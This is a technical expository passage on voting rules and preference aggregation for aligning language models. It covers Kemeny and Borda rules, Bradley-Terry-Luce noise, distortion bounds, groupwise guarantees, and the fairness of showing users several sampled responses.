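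Young applies independence of irrelevant alternatives only to neighbours in the group's final ranking. If some options occupy consecutive places, their order must stay the same when we ignore everything above and below them. Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies this condition and four standard requirements: it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, respects unanimous preferences, and, if two separate groups reach the same ranking, keeps that ranking when their votes are combined. Since Kemeny's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, this result supports choosing the Condorcet winner.

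Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. Maskin's replacement lets the result for two options depend on both their order in each voter's ranking and the number of options ranked between them, as Gendler (2024) explains in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*. Only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with several other axioms that most voting rules meet. Maskin's proof assumes a continuous population of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to finite groups by adding an axiom.

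But the number of options ranked between two others is a crude measure of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. If a voter ranks Paul first, Jack second and Peter third, adding three near-copies of Jack puts four options between Paul and Peter, but the voter's preference for Paul over Peter is no stronger than before.

Borda's rule also tends to favour options that many people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for compromise, but note the common criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Whether this is desirable depends on the prompt. A bland answer may suit a question about a divisive subject but not a request for a joke.

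### A mild majority against a strong minority

Neither standard measures strength of preference directly. Suppose we could, and that two options had these utilities:

| | Share of people | Utility of x | Utility of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 51% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Minority | 49% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.70 |

If everyone votes for the option they value more, x wins by 51% to 49%, although y's average utility is more than twice x's. Borda's rule also chooses x, because with only two options voters can't rank anything between them.

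The averages make sense only if a utility of 0.9 means the same for everyone, which we can't verify from people's choices. Asking people how strongly they feel would also give them a reason to exaggerate. Equal votes avoid both problems, but they ignore differences in strength of preference that may be real and large.

Random variation in people's choices can make up for some of this. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model of their own and prefers x to y with probability

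1 / (1 + e^−η(u(x) − u(y)))

where u is that person's utility and η is the *sharpness* of their choices. With η = 5, members of the majority choose x only 56% of the time, because they hardly care, while members of the minority choose y 98% of the time. Option y then wins with 70% of the vote. Option x becomes the Condorcet winner only if η is above about 78, at which point even people with a mild preference almost always vote for it. Sharper choices give us less information about how much people care.

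### Mistakes or different interests

Young argues that what a voting rule should do depends on why people disagree. Members of a central bank's board may all want the same growth rate and disagree only about which interest rate will achieve it. Their votes are then noisy signals of the correct interest rate, and a good rule picks the one most likely to be correct. In other groups, people want different things, so there is no correct answer to estimate and a good rule finds a fair compromise.

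Even when there is a correct answer, the Condorcet winner isn't always the best estimate of it, as Young had pointed out in 1988. Condorcet's 81 voters show why. Suppose one of the six rankings is correct, all six are equally likely beforehand, and each voter judges each pair correctly with probability p, independently of everything else. A ranking that agrees with s of the pairwise votes then has a probability proportional to (p/(1 − p))^s. Adding up the two rankings that put each man first gives:

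| Voters' accuracy p | Chance that Peter is best | Chance that Paul is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 48% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 40% |

Peter and Paul are level when voters' accuracy is about 0.515. When voters are reliable, only the rankings Peter–Paul–Jack and Paul–Peter–Jack are plausible, and they differ only in the order of Peter and Paul, whose direct contest Peter won. Other rankings remain plausible if voters are barely better than a coin toss, and Paul then benefits from having a larger lead over Jack than Peter has.

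This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge. If similar options are harder to tell apart, as in the BTL model, the size of each man's lead over Jack is evidence of how good he is. The most probable BTL rewards put Paul first. So Borda's rule may be the better estimator in a sample of noisy votes about a shared standard, even though both rules would choose the same option in a large enough sample from a BTL population.

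When voters have different interests, Young again recommends Kemeny's ranking, this time as a compromise, so Peter comes first. But Kemeny's rule counts every disagreement with a voter's ranking equally, however much the voter cares about it, so the objection about strength of preference still applies.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how serious that objection can become in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The *distortion* of a choice is the highest achievable average utility divided by that choice's average utility. In the table with a mild majority, choosing x has a distortion of 2.1. A rule's distortion is the highest distortion its choices can have across all possible populations.

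They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person follows their own BTL model with the same sharpness η (which they write as β), and that the rule has unlimited comparisons. The scale determines what η means: someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−η). People don't have to use the whole scale, so someone's favourite may be worth only 0.01 to them.

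If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

for every number of options. For large η this is about η/2. A maximal lottery achieves it exactly, so the guarantee also covers choosing a Condorcet winner when there is one. Choosing the option with the highest Bradley-Terry score can lose a factor of at least about η when η is large, or twice as much. Gölz and colleagues also prove that this loss is never more than the square of the best possible bound.

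| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the top Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Consider people who value x at u and y at v. As the gap between u and v grows from zero, x's lead over y among them (the share who choose x minus the share who choose y) at first rises with a slope of η/2, then flattens out, and reaches T = (1 − e^−η)/(1 + e^−η) at a gap of 1. It follows that the lead is never more than

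(η/2)u − Tv

Averaged over the population, the lottery's lead over the best option is at most (η/2)W − TW*, where W is the lottery's average utility and W* is that of the best option. A maximal lottery never has a negative lead over anything, so W*/W is at most η/(2T), which is the formula above. The proof for Bradley-Terry scores has to compare both options with an average rival, so it uses the inequality twice, which produces the square.

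For an example close to the worst case, let η be 10. Suppose 4.7% of people value a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 95.3% value a at 0 and b at 0.01. The larger group only slightly prefers b, so its members choose b just 52.5% of the time, but b still wins with 50.03% of the vote. Option b is the Condorcet winner, yet its average utility is 0.0095, compared with 0.047 for a.

Slightly enlarging the minority makes the two options tie. If we then add many more options like b, every pair is tied, and single comparisons can't distinguish a from the others. If people answer several questions each, a rule might identify the minority from patterns in individual answers. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any rule that gives an option that loses to every other option at most an equal share of the probability. Some of the loss therefore comes from respecting majorities at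 all.

In the last example, b has a fifth of a's average utility, but choosing b loses less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is larger in some other populations. Suppose 47% of people assign utility 1 to a and 0 to b, while 53% assign 0 to a and 0.3 to b. When η is 10, b still wins narrowly, although its average utility is 0.16 and a's is 0.47.

Fitted rewards can do much worse when training has to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the model almost always gives a or b, but most of the comparisons are between one of them and a third response, c. Their fitted rewards then depend mainly on how they do against c, which the model can rarely give, and the distortion can grow exponentially with η. The guarantee for Nash learning is still about η/2, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the original model.

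### Serving people who prefer something else

High average utility can still leave some people badly served. If a model always gives the Condorcet winner, users who prefer another response never get it, even if they make up 49% of users. Liu and colleagues consider this a fairness problem, especially for prompts that ask for opinions. There is much less reason to vary the response when a question has one correct answer.

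One remedy is to give different people different responses. If half of all users value only x and the other half value only y, any single lottery gives users half the maximum value on average, but a model given each user's type can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion guarantee to overlapping groups, such as age groups and parents. Its method learns a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. The method is designed so that, within every group, no fixed lottery would be much more popular on average.

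They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six groups, one of which was the whole population. The method was trained on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee uniformly at random. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but made several groups worse off than random choice did. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so the gain may be smaller for groups chosen without it. A majority can still outvote a minority within a group.

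Another remedy is to show each user several responses and let them pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that this doesn't help if training has collapsed the model onto a Condorcet winner, because every sample is the same. With two possible responses, preferred by 51% and 49% of users, the share of users who don't see their favourite is:

| Responses shown | Model always gives the winner | Model gives each response half the time |
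|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 25% |
| 3 | 49% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 49% | 3% |

Always giving the winner is better by one percentage point when users see a single response, and much worse when they see more.

Cai and Zheng show that, however many responses are possible, there is a model for which at least k/(k + 1) of users on average like one of k independent samples at least as much as any single competing response. That is 67% for two samples and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. If we draw k + 1 responses from one model, each is equally likely to be a user's favourite, so any one of them beats the other k at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. Cai and Zheng treat training as a game between k + 1 copies of the model, in which each copy tries to beat all the others at once. In equilibrium, no other response can beat k samples more often than the model's own responses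 do. Training is not guaranteed in general to reach this equilibrium when k is above 1, and the result assumes that users, or software acting for them, can identify their favourite among the samples.

When users can be shown more than one response, the best selection may exclude the Condorcet winner. Suppose 40% of users rank three responses left, centre, right, another 40% rank them right, centre, left, and the remaining 20% put centre first. Centre beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, and is the natural choice if everyone must get the same single response. But showing both left and right gives 80% of users their favourite, while any pair that includes centre gives only 60% theirs.
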